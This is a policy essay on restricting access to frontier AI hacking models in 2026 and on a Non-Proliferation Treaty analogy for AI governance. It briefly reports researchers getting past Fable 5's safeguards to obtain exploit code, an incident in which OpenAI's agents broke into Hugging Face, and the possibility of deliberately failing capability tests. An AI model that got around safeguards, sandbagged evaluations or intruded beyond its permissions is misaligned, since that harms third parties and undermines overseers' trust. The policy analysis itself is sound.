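In a letter dated 12 June, ten days after the voluntary order, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, so it restricted use inside the laboratory, which the order had not done. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

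The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It later tested other models and said that several weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, the directive withheld from foreigners something they could get elsewhere, including from China.

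The legal basis was also new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce relied on its power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also relied on its power to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. But the department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving its code, is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that authority. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

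Nationality was a poor way to separate trusted users from untrusted ones. The rule treated a British water company the same as a Russian intelligence officer, and an American criminal better than either. It also denied defenders access. On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Fatimah (2026) reported in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that more than 100 companies and institutions would get Mythos 5, but said it was unclear which ones. Anthropic's overseas partners were still waiting on 30 June. Americans run software that foreigners maintain, so keeping those partners out could leave flaws in American systems too.

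Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also refused more harmless programming requests. The government had thus obtained changes to a model for the general public, as well as a promise of earlier access for itself to Anthropic's models and safeguards.

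### From the companies' lists to the government's

The Trump administration asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI previewed the model on 26 June, and the government had to clear customers before they could use it (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). According to a person familiar with the matter, cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the administration made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and it wanted to be sure that the safeguards were adequate. OpenAI complied but said, in a statement quoted by O'Brien, that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

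The limits were gone by 8 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a White House official who denied that the administration had given OpenAI clearance, saying "no such permission is required or granted". That may be legally accurate, but two weeks before OpenAI's preview the government had forced a competitor to take two models off the market, and its requests carry more weight after that.

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the executive order had called for. The White House (2026) describes it as a system for companies and open-source projects to receive reports of flaws and repair them. CNBC's sources, as summarized by Quartz (2026), said it would also be a central body with authority to decide which partners get new models, and that companies would need its approval before adding anyone to Glasswing or Daybreak. The White House answered that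 participation was voluntary, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

Officials and the leading companies agreed on the review framework at a meeting on 4 August, but the administration did not publish it. Nolan's sources said that it covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national-security risk, though one said it does not clearly define either phrase. It appears to exclude open-weight models. During the review, the developer's employees would reportedly have limited access to the model. If the government enforces that limit, the rule will be unusual in restricting those who have the model as well as those who are denied it.

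CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticized the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It proposed published criteria for trusted partners and independent assessment by federally funded research centres. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence institute, had already complained in June that access rules were ad hoc and that the question of who may use these models was moving from open politics into national security.

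| Restricted system | Who can use it | Who selects them | Stated reason | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, from April | About 50 organizations, then about 200 | Anthropic, with government objections in April | Time to repair software | No fixed end |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | A small group of customers | OpenAI, with government clearance | Checking safeguards | About two weeks |
| Mythos 5.2, autumn | Vetted security teams and life scientists | Anthropic | Risk of misuse | No fixed end |
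| Full cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra | A small group of testers | OpenAI | Risk of misuse | No fixed end |
| Covered models under the order | The US government, before trusted partners | Developers volunteer; the NSA's director decides what is covered | National security | Up to 30 days |
| Unreleased models | The developer's staff | The developer | Development and testing | As long as the developer likes |

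### Flaws found and flaws repaired

The case for these restrictions is that selected defenders will repair software before attackers can get similar tools. Anthropic reported at the start of June that Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. That is impressive for about eight weeks' work, though the figure comes from the company that sells the model. But attackers can still exploit a flaw until it is repaired. In the announcement, Anthropic did not say how many flaws had been repaired, and it acknowledged that verifying, disclosing and patching them had become the bottleneck.

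At that rate, the partners were finding roughly 180 serious flaws a day. If they and the maintainers they alerted could repair 100 a day, an invented figure, the backlog would grow by about 80 a day and reach about 4,400 after eight weeks. Finding flaws faster helps only as far as people can keep up with the results.

Independent figures also suggest that writing a patch can be much quicker than getting it onto everyone's machines. In DARPA's contest, the AI systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* looked at flaws in firewalls and similar devices that attackers were already exploiting, and found that organizations completely fixed only about 54 percent of them over the year, taking a median of 32 days. These figures predate Mythos, and AI may have shortened some of the delays, but a hospital still has to find a time when it can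 safely restart its equipment.

The value of a head start depends on these delays. Let *L* be the time until attackers have a comparable model, *d* the time defenders need to find a flaw, and *r* the further time until a particular user has installed the repair. The head start protects that user from that flaw only if *d* + *r* < *L*. A lead of 90 days is enough if the search takes 30 days and the repair 32, but no lead is long enough for a user who never installs the repair. Publishing the repair can even increase the risk to such a user, because attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program.

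Glasswing can help people outside it only if its partners pass on what they find. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. Glasswing's two hundred partners are at most about a thousandth of that number. Their fixes help far more people than the partners themselves because so many others depend on their code, but they will not repair software that only a local utility uses.

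### How long exclusivity lasts

In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. The first rival seems to have arrived sooner. An anonymous source described GPT-5.6 as "Mythos-like", though this comparison does not come from a published test. If the source was right, OpenAI had matched Mythos Preview about eleven weeks after Anthropic announced it. OpenAI also restricted access to its model at first, so one more developer had such a model but attackers did not have free access to it.

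Open-weight models matter more for this purpose because nobody can withdraw them or monitor what their users do. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, put the lag at four to eight months. If the same lags apply from April 2026, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between July and December of that year.

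Both estimates are older than Mythos and concern general performance, so neither settles how long the lag in hacking is. It could be longer if hacking skill depends on costly training that open-weight developers skip, or shorter for an attacker who needs only one narrow skill. For example, Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7 could identify the flaws in the Amazon report, but this doesn't mean that it equalled Mythos at finding new ones.

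A lead of three to twelve months is long enough for a well-run company to repair its most important programs, but too short for the slowest organizations to replace old equipment. This is a reason to use the lead to repair software that many people share and to help with installing the repairs. Anthropic says it is shifting its support from finding flaws towards disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the fixes.

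### A head start or permanent denial

A restriction gives defenders a temporary head start, rather than permanently denying a model to everyone else, if it ends on a date or when some condition is met, such as better safeguards. The restrictions on these models' general abilities were clearly temporary, since the public got Fable 5 nine weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.6 within about two weeks of its preview.

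The hacking functions that Anthropic has reserved in Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 are harder to classify. Each version's advantage may be temporary, but if a stronger restricted model always replaces it, outsiders remain behind indefinitely. A company can catch up by passing verification, but a foreign government that Washington doesn't trust probably cannot, whatever precautions it takes.

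Slow repair is a reasonable argument for permanently denying attackers the better tool, since nearly half of a group of known, actively exploited flaws stay open for a year. But the programmes of 2026 could not do this, because they control access only to particular models on American companies' computers. Permanent denial would require someone to stop Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and every other developer from training and publishing an equal model, and to keep stopping them as training costs fell.

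## The Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain and an AI version of it

The holders of a technology usually cannot deny it to others permanently without some cooperation from the parties they exclude. The access programmes of 2026 did not seek that cooperation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was a bargain for it, in which most states promised to forgo nuclear weapons and received several promises in return. An AI version would need to offer excluded states something they want without giving them the means to build dangerous agents.

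### The exchange, article by article

Articles I and II contain the core of the treaty. Article I bans the five nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control of them, to anyone, even an ally. In Article II, the other members promise to forgo these weapons. But Article I, in the text published by UNODA, does not stop the five from helping one another design better weapons. A similar gap in an AI treaty would let those allowed to hold restricted agents work together on stronger ones.

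Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify that no nuclear material from its peaceful activities goes into weapons. The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept these inspections.

In return, Article IV recognizes every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. In the 1960s some engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions, and Article V promises non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits of such explosions at a price that excludes research costs. The nuclear powers would have kept the devices and set off the explosions for other states, much as an AI developer keeps its model and sells the answers, but they never provided this service.

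Article VI commits members to negotiate disarmament in good faith but sets no deadline, and members have long argued about what it requires. Article IX sets a cut-off date of 1967, so India, which exploded its first device in 1974, could join only by giving up the bomb. Under Article X, a member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must explain its reasons to the other members and the Security Council, but it doesn't need anyone's permission.

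The treaty's ban on acquiring nuclear weapons is much easier to enforce than its promises to share peaceful nuclear technology and negotiate disarmament. A non-nuclear state that builds a bomb has plainly broken Article II, and inspectors may detect the work before it is finished. A nuclear power that shares little technology or negotiates half-heartedly can claim to have kept its word, because Articles IV and VI set no quantities or deadlines.

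### Why states without the bomb accepted it

The superpowers' first draft offered other states much less. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban transfers of nuclear weapons. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a working paper on technology races, describes how other governments, including several close to being able to build a bomb, objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots. Argentina called the result "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*. From the second half of 1967 the superpowers revised the draft to guarantee access to peaceful technology.

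The UN General Assembly approved the text on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), a reprint by the American Society of International Law. Some of the states with the most to lose abstained. The IAEA's list of the votes records abstentions by France, which already had the bomb; India, which later built one; and Argentina and Brazil, which had weapons programmes of their own.

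Some scholars doubt that the treaty was a trade. Dane Swango argues that the United States had not committed to helping states that renounced the bomb, and that it was willing to share technology with some that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager answer that the offer was still essential to winning over the other states. Both may be right, since a government can accept a promise that the other side intends to interpret narrowly. The treaty became more of a trade after India's nuclear test, when most major suppliers began to make their assistance conditional on joining nonproliferation agreements.

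States also had security reasons to join. In a history of nonproliferation for the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud describes how the United States reassured allies that gave up their nuclear ambitions, while the Soviet Union suppressed those of its own allies. Joining also let a state show its neighbours that it was not seeking the bomb, which gave them less reason to seek one. But the strongest protection came from alliances, so only allies had it. A similar promise to defend states against rogue agents might satisfy Japan or Poland, but would do little to reassure a state that mainly fears the enforcer.

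### The permanent extension of 1995

The treaty originally had a term of 25 years, after which a majority of its members had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. In 1995 the nuclear powers needed the votes of states that the treaty barred from having nuclear weapons. On 11 May the members' conference made the treaty permanent. According to America's Best History, the decisions that came with the extension included a process for judging how well the treaty was working and a resolution in favour of a Middle East without nuclear weapons. Governments completed a test-ban treaty the next year, but it has not entered into force, and the Middle East has no nuclear-weapon-free zone.

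Since then, the majority without nuclear weapons has been unable to threaten to let the treaty lapse. It can complain at the review conferences held every five years, but any amendment needs the consent of all five nuclear-weapon states. A single state can still withdraw, though it would alarm its neighbours and might lose its suppliers.

Permanence also had advantages for the excluded states. If the treaty had been due to expire in 2020, each member would have had to prepare for the possibility that its neighbours would start building bombs in 2021. A renewal date in an AI treaty would give excluded states a way to hold the enforcers to their promises, but it would also encourage everyone to keep an agent programme in reserve.

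### Whether the treaty limited the spread of weapons

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Today nine states have nuclear weapons, according to Asterisk: the five the treaty recognizes, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six warheads and dismantled them. Kennedy's forecast was far too high, but that is only weak evidence that the treaty worked, because he may have overestimated how many governments wanted the bomb.

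The secret study behind his warning named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four eventually did. China and Israel had the bomb before the treaty opened for signature, and India and South Africa built theirs outside it. The other four joined the treaty and never built one. Three of these, Australia, Japan and West Germany, were also American allies, so both the treaty and the alliance may have kept them from building a bomb. Sweden was neutral, so it is better evidence that the treaty worked, but one country is not enough to settle the question.

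North Korea is the only member to have withdrawn, and no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections, as CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out. Members have tried, though. Iraq ran a covert programme until the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended it.

Simply comparing members with outsiders would overstate the treaty's effect, because the states with no wish for nuclear weapons were the readiest to sign. Suppose that 30 of 100 states want the bomb, and that each of the 30 has a 10 percent chance of pursuing it in a given year, whether or not it signs the treaty. The other 70 have no interest. If all 70 join, along with 10 of the 30, the yearly rate of pursuit is 10 percent among outsiders and 1.25 percent among members. The members' rate is one-eighth of the outsiders' even though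 the treaty has no effect in this example.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 study. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains their design. They compared country-years, such as Brazil in 1975. They estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty, given its circumstances, then paired country-years that were similar in this and other respects but differed in membership. In the matched sample, the estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members.

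Matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure. Leaders who want a bomb have good reason to hide their intentions, so two countries may look alike in the data when their intentions differ. Fuhrmann and Lupu's checks suggest that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result. CSIS considers their study the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that anyone can fully isolate the treaty's effect. Of 13 statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six associated the treaty with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

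The treaty probably reduced proliferation, though by less than the gap between Kennedy's forecast and today's count of nuclear-armed states. Other measures also helped a great deal. Supplier countries tightened their export rules after 1974, the UN imposed sanctions on several governments, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. Anyone who cites this record to propose an AI version has to include similar measures or explain why AI would not need them.

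### A leader, a laggard and the gap between them

Stafford and Trager turn the nuclear bargain into a mathematical model of two states competing over AI, one leading and the other lagging. Each has a stock of basic AI knowledge, counted in units. In every period, a state chooses whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research may yield a new unit of knowledge, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. The race ends when a state reaches "transformative AI", which happens at some unknown level of knowledge. The winner then receives a benefit in every later period, and the loser incurs a loss.

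Knowledge is also valuable in the meantime. Each unit yields a total benefit of α per period, which the states split equally if both have it. Suppose the leader has ten units and the laggard has eight of the same ones. Each state gets 4α from the eight they share, and the leader gets another 2α from the two it alone has. If the leader gives away one more unit, its benefit falls from 6α to 5.5α and the laggard's rises from 4α to 4.5α. The leader therefore loses more by sharing when α is high.

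Under the proposed deal, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it shares one older discovery with the laggard, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader does not have to share after the discovery that brings transformative AI. If either side breaks the deal, sharing ends for good and both act as they would have without the deal, which usually means a race. The deal lasts only if both states expect to do at least as well by keeping it as by breaking it.

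When α is low, a distant laggard is the easiest to persuade, since one that is far enough behind gives up even without a deal. When α is moderately high and winning matters a great deal, a deal requires a gap that is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, research succeeds in 40 percent of periods, one discovery in ten brings transformative AI, and the payoff is 1 per period for winning and −4 for losing. A deal is then possible only at a gap of two units. At one unit, the laggard would rather race because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader. At three or more, the leader would rather race because it will probably win anyway and can keep its discoveries to itself.

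When the penalty for losing falls from 4 to 1, the two states never reach a deal. The laggard would accept one at any gap, but the leader no longer fears the race enough to agree. Higher stakes can therefore make cooperation easier, but only if α is not too high. Above a certain α, both states want to do their own research regardless of the gap.

The deal does not need perfect monitoring. In one extension of the model, the laggard can do research in secret but cannot openly use what it finds, and an accident would reveal the research. If transformative AI is a long way off, or accidents are likely or harmful, cheating isn't worth the expense. In another extension, the leader can hide its discoveries, so the two agree that it will share one unit at regular intervals. This can also work, though a run of bad luck may leave the leader with nothing to share and end the deal by mistake. Each extension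 removes monitoring for one side only, and a deal survives only for some parameter values. Stafford and Trager still expect that real agreements would often need some way to detect large-scale cheating.

They also consider having the leader pay the laggard in money. As the leader pulls ahead, it has less reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and may refuse the deal from the start. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its word. In some cases only payments work, but sharing knowledge works better when discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is still far away.

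This is awkward for the most obvious AI bargain, in which excluded states give up agents and get AI services over the internet. Stafford and Trager mention remote access as another way to compensate a laggard, but do not model it. Remote access would presumably work more like money than knowledge, because the customer does not learn how to build the system and the supplier can switch it off. When Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, its foreign customers had no copy to use instead. A state that had given up its own AI research for this access would be in a weak position to complain.

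The model leaves out most of what an enforcer would do. It has two players and no sabotage or war, and it ends when one wins. The laggard agrees to lose because it expects the alternatives to be worse, and nothing in the model protects it afterwards. The model supports the idea of trading technology for restraint, but not the further idea that the winner would defend everyone else.

### Chips in return for inspection

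Belfield (2024) proposes a bargain over hardware in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that an international AI agency had found compliant with its safeguards. To comply, a country would have to regulate its largest training runs and keep track of its chips. Advanced chips go out of date within a few years, so a country could not buy one large batch and then ignore the rules.

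Belfield expects the agreement to grow out of existing American export controls in four phases:

1. Companies give each advanced chip a unique identity and report its transfers to a registry, which could begin with just six firms.
2. Auditors make random checks and hold the last recorded owner responsible for any missing chip.
3. Manufacturers build in controls. A chip might confirm its location, refuse to connect to a large cluster, or stop working without regular approval. Several parties might also have to approve a training run before its chips would start.
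4. Members withhold chips from countries outside the safeguards.

A few companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the main steps in making these chips. Many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three manufacturers, compared with between 6 and 59 for each type of equipment covered by the main nuclear export controls. This concentration gives the five governments considerable leverage. Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling, home-grown chip industries and training methods that need less computing power. He also expects countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent the hierarchy.

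Belfield's proposed NPT for AI resembles the treaty's export rule in Article III more than its division into classes in Article II. It has no cut-off date, and a country that is refused chips can qualify later. The countries that make the chips would run it as a licensing system, and a compliant country could train agents. It would become a two-tier regime only if a further rule allowed some members to train agents and forbade others from doing so, whatever precautions they took.

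*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes three kinds of nonproliferation measures aimed at terrorists and other rogue actors. Compute security means licensing and tracking advanced chips much as governments track enriched uranium. Information security means protecting model parameters and research from thieves and disloyal staff, although Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect it to stop a rival superpower from obtaining either. AI security means building safeguards into models and checking customers who ask for dangerous functions. The paper also suggests an international agreement not to publish the parameters of models with the skills of an expert virologist. Hatz (2025) includes the paper among the 43 works reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*.

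These measures would keep dangerous models from small groups while leaving more than one great power with advanced AI. Excluded states would gain safety from terrorists, but no equivalent of Article IV's promise to share technology. Hatz also describes two proposals that include sharing. "Chips for Peace" combines domestic regulation, shared benefits and restrictions on countries that do not take part. "NPT+" would allow limited proliferation of advanced AI, with rules for its use.

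### Where AI differs from the bomb

Because uranium can be in only one place at a time, inspectors who measure a country's stock and find it all there know that none has gone into a weapon. They can't tell whether someone has copied an AI model by finding its parameters on the right server. Chips are also physical objects, so controlling them partly restores the inspectors' advantage, but this does less to stop someone who obtains a finished model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Hatz reports that even leading advocates of chip controls accept that nuclear technology has no close parallel to the release of a trained model.

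AI agents' commercial value makes them harder to give up than nuclear weapons. A country without nuclear weapons can still have nuclear power stations and loses no customers, but a country without AI agents might lose business in software, finance and logistics to countries that have them. In Stafford and Trager's model, this corresponds to a high α, which makes the laggard keener to do its own research and the leader less willing to share. Countries would lose less business if the ban covered only the most dangerous agents, but inspectors would have to be able to tell those apart from the useful ones.

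The treaty also depends on governments controlling the technology they promise to withhold or share. The first nuclear powers developed their bombs in state programmes, but private companies own the leading AI models. A government that signed an AI version of Article IV would be promising other countries technology that belongs to Anthropic or OpenAI, so it would need the legal power to make the company share it or the money to buy it. An AI version of Article I would require authority over remote access, which the US Commerce Department may not have had in June 2026.

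Nuclear explosions made it relatively simple to decide which countries counted as nuclear-weapon states, and they revealed when another country had acquired the technology. India's 1974 test led other governments to tighten their controls. AI agents improve gradually, and a developer can test one without outsiders noticing. An AI treaty would have to rely on a test score instead, and a country that wanted to avoid the restrictions could fail the test on purpose. Some events do attract attention, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but that was an accident at a leading developer and did not reveal that a new country had acquired the technology.

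The hardest problem is that sharing the benefits of AI may also share the means to build agents. The nuclear bargain had this weakness too. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that states which receive help with civilian nuclear technology are more likely to pursue weapons, although one of the studies also found that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. But a country with a nuclear power station still needs enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb, and producing either takes large facilities that inspectors can watch. To build an agent, a country that has received a capable AI model may need only some tools and a program that runs the model in a loop.

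The holders could reduce this risk by offering remote access instead of models or chips. But excluded states would then depend on the holders' goodwill. They would also lose the ability to resume the race, and in Stafford and Trager's model that ability makes a sharing deal self-enforcing.

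## What excluded states have objected to, and what they did about it

States that gave up nuclear weapons also depend on the goodwill of those that kept them, and they have complained about it since the 1960s. Their speeches tend to combine four complaints. They object to unequal status, because the rules forbid some states what they permit others, and to broken promises, when the holders fail to deliver what they offered in exchange. They also object to losing useful technology when a ban on dangerous technology covers it too, and to being exposed to whatever the holders choose to do with their power.

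These complaints call for different remedies. A reactor may satisfy a state that wants electricity, but it doesn't help a state that fears its neighbour's missiles. A state that objects to its lower status would still object even if the holders kept every promise and protected everyone. Only equal rules, or becoming a holder itself, would end that complaint.

### India's refusal to join

India helped negotiate the treaty but declined to sign it in 1968. In May 1998, it carried out five nuclear tests. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee, defended them to an American audience in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998).

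Singh's best-known argument is about status. Western governments say that nuclear deterrence keeps them safe, so he asks "by what reasoning will it not work in India?" He demands either disarmament for all or equal security for all. He does not consider the holders' answer that each new nuclear power may add to the risk of accident or war, even if deterrence usually works. That answer supports limiting the number of holders, but it doesn't explain why they should be these five.

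Much of the article is about India's vulnerability. China fought a border war with India in 1962 and tested its first nuclear bomb two years later. Indian leaders then looked for international security guarantees and found none. By the 1990s, Singh writes, nuclear powers protected nearly everyone outside Africa and southern Asia. He also accuses China of helping Pakistan with nuclear weapons and Washington of letting it happen. If he was right, one of the recognized nuclear powers was spreading the technology without being punished.

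The complaint about a broken promise is weaker coming from India, because the five owed nothing under the treaty to a country that had never joined. Singh objects instead to the treaty's permanent extension in 1995, which he thinks legitimized the five arsenals forever. He also calls it coercion that the test-ban treaty could not take effect without India.

After the tests, it was less clear whether India wanted to abolish the two-tier system or just move into the upper tier. Singh still called for universal disarmament, but he also declared India a nuclear-weapon state and said this status was not for others to grant.

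Singh was defending his own government's decision, and others explained it differently. A critic in Himal Southasian argued that the nuclear threat to India had fallen before the tests, and that principled objections to "nuclear apartheid" had nothing to do with them. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the decision to a consensus among Indian leaders that the weapons were essential to security, and to a widespread public desire for international recognition. That desire is partly a complaint about status, so the treaty's division of states into two classes may have contributed even if Singh's stated principles played no part. But that division had existed for thirty years, so it cannot explain why India tested in 1998. The election that March, which brought Singh's party to power, explains the timing better.

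### The argument over Article VI

The nuclear powers and their critics disagree about whether Article VI's duty to negotiate disarmament in good faith includes finishing the negotiations. In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges split on that question in their July 1996 opinion, but they agreed unanimously that states must pursue disarmament negotiations and bring them to a conclusion. Singh cites the opinion with approval and complains that every other nuclear power decried it.

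The opinion was advisory and not binding. In 2007 Christopher Ford, then an American diplomat, argued that Article VI requires a sincere effort but cannot require a result, since an agreement also depends on the other side. This reading is fair to a state whose rivals refuse to negotiate, but it also means that a holder could negotiate indefinitely and keep its weapons without breaching the treaty.

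The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear devices, sued all nine nuclear-armed states in 2014 to get a binding ruling. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went forward. The court dismissed them in 2016 because it found that the parties had no legal dispute when the Marshall Islands sued, and it never decided whether anyone had broken Article VI.

The holders can point to a fall in the world's nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 today. However, nearly all of the cuts were American and Soviet or Russian, and the end of the Cold War probably contributed more to them than Article VI did. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons, expired in February 2026.

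### Iran, Ukraine and the holders' power

Iran complains of both lost benefits and exposure. It says Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives it the right to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes. The United States replies that Iran has enriched uranium to levels with no civilian use and refuses to give inspectors the access they need. The treaty gives this right only to states that do not seek nuclear weapons, so the two governments are arguing about whether Iran has forfeited it.

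In June 2025 and again from February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that Iran and other states protested that two nuclear-armed countries had struck nuclear facilities under international safeguards in a country without nuclear weapons. The attackers said they were preventing an Iranian bomb, but Iran saw these self-appointed enforcers as the threat.

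Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s, and in 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise when it seized Crimea in 2014, and it launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine had never had full control of the weapons, so keeping them might not have protected it. But the broken promise gives other governments reason to doubt similar assurances when they consider giving up a powerful technology that another state will keep.

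### Review conferences without agreement

An NPT review conference's final document needs every member's approval. The last conference to adopt one was in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The next three, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, ended without one.

In both failures, a state with nuclear weapons, rather than an excluded state, blocked a text that most others could accept. The United States did so in 2015 over a proposed conference on banning weapons of mass destruction from the Middle East, and Russia did so in 2022 over references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station.

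In 2026 the immediate obstacle was a sentence in the draft stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Flatoff and Kimball's diplomatic sources said the United States insisted on it. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. On 22 May the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the draft forward.

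By then the five nuclear-weapon states had already weakened it. Flatoff and Kimball describe how these states, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce their arsenals. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what was removed or weakened between the first draft and the last, including criticism of states that modernize or expand their arsenals, a successor to New START, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. That principle was central to what excluded states feared they had given away in 1995.

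Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the Iran war and the five powers' resistance to serious talks on disarmament. The excluded states mostly compromised. Ireland, speaking for itself and five others including Brazil and South Africa, contrasted their flexibility with that of the nuclear powers, but none of the six threatened to leave.

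Failed conferences are a poor measure of how well the treaty is working. The conferences of 1980, 1990 and 2005 also ended without a consensus document, yet South Africa, China and France all joined the treaty within two years of the 1990 failure. The treaty's obligations remain in force even when a conference fails to agree on a document.

### Leaving, cheating, withholding help and building something else

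Leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the rarest response. North Korea joined in 1985, and inspectors later discovered that it had secretly extracted plutonium. In March 1993 it gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal, then suspended the notice one day before it took effect. A deal with the United States held for some years but collapsed in late 2002, after Washington accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving and claimed that only one day of its notice remained, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb.

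North Korea said it withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty because of American hostility, including the threat of a pre-emptive attack, so its stated complaint was about its vulnerability. It had also been cheating long before it left, which suggests that withdrawal was a late step in a weapons programme rather than a protest against the treaty's inequality.

Cheating leaves less evidence of a state's motives. Iraq, Libya and Syria all ran secret weapons programmes as members. A government that denies having a weapons programme cannot also say that it started one because the nuclear powers had neglected Article VI.

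Withholding cooperation is easier and more common. After the discoveries in Iraq and North Korea, the International Atomic Energy Agency wrote a voluntary Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access. Asterisk counted 140 states that had accepted it. Brazil has not. In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil said it would accept no additions to the treaty's restrictions until the nuclear powers had made progress on disarming. This is an unusually explicit link between a broken promise and lost cooperation. Brazil also has a commercial reason to limit inspections, because it wants to protect the design of its enrichment machines.

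The last response is to build a rival institution. In July 2017, after years of frustration over Article VI, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The treaty, in force since January 2021, applies the same terms to every member. According to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, members may not develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or allow anyone to deploy them on their territory.

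The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has 75 parties, and another 26 states have signed but not ratified it, according to WSOC-TV's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. Growth has slowed, with only two new parties since February 2025. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted its first review conference, which ended in December 2026. The treaty addresses the complaint about status on paper, but it has not eliminated any warheads.

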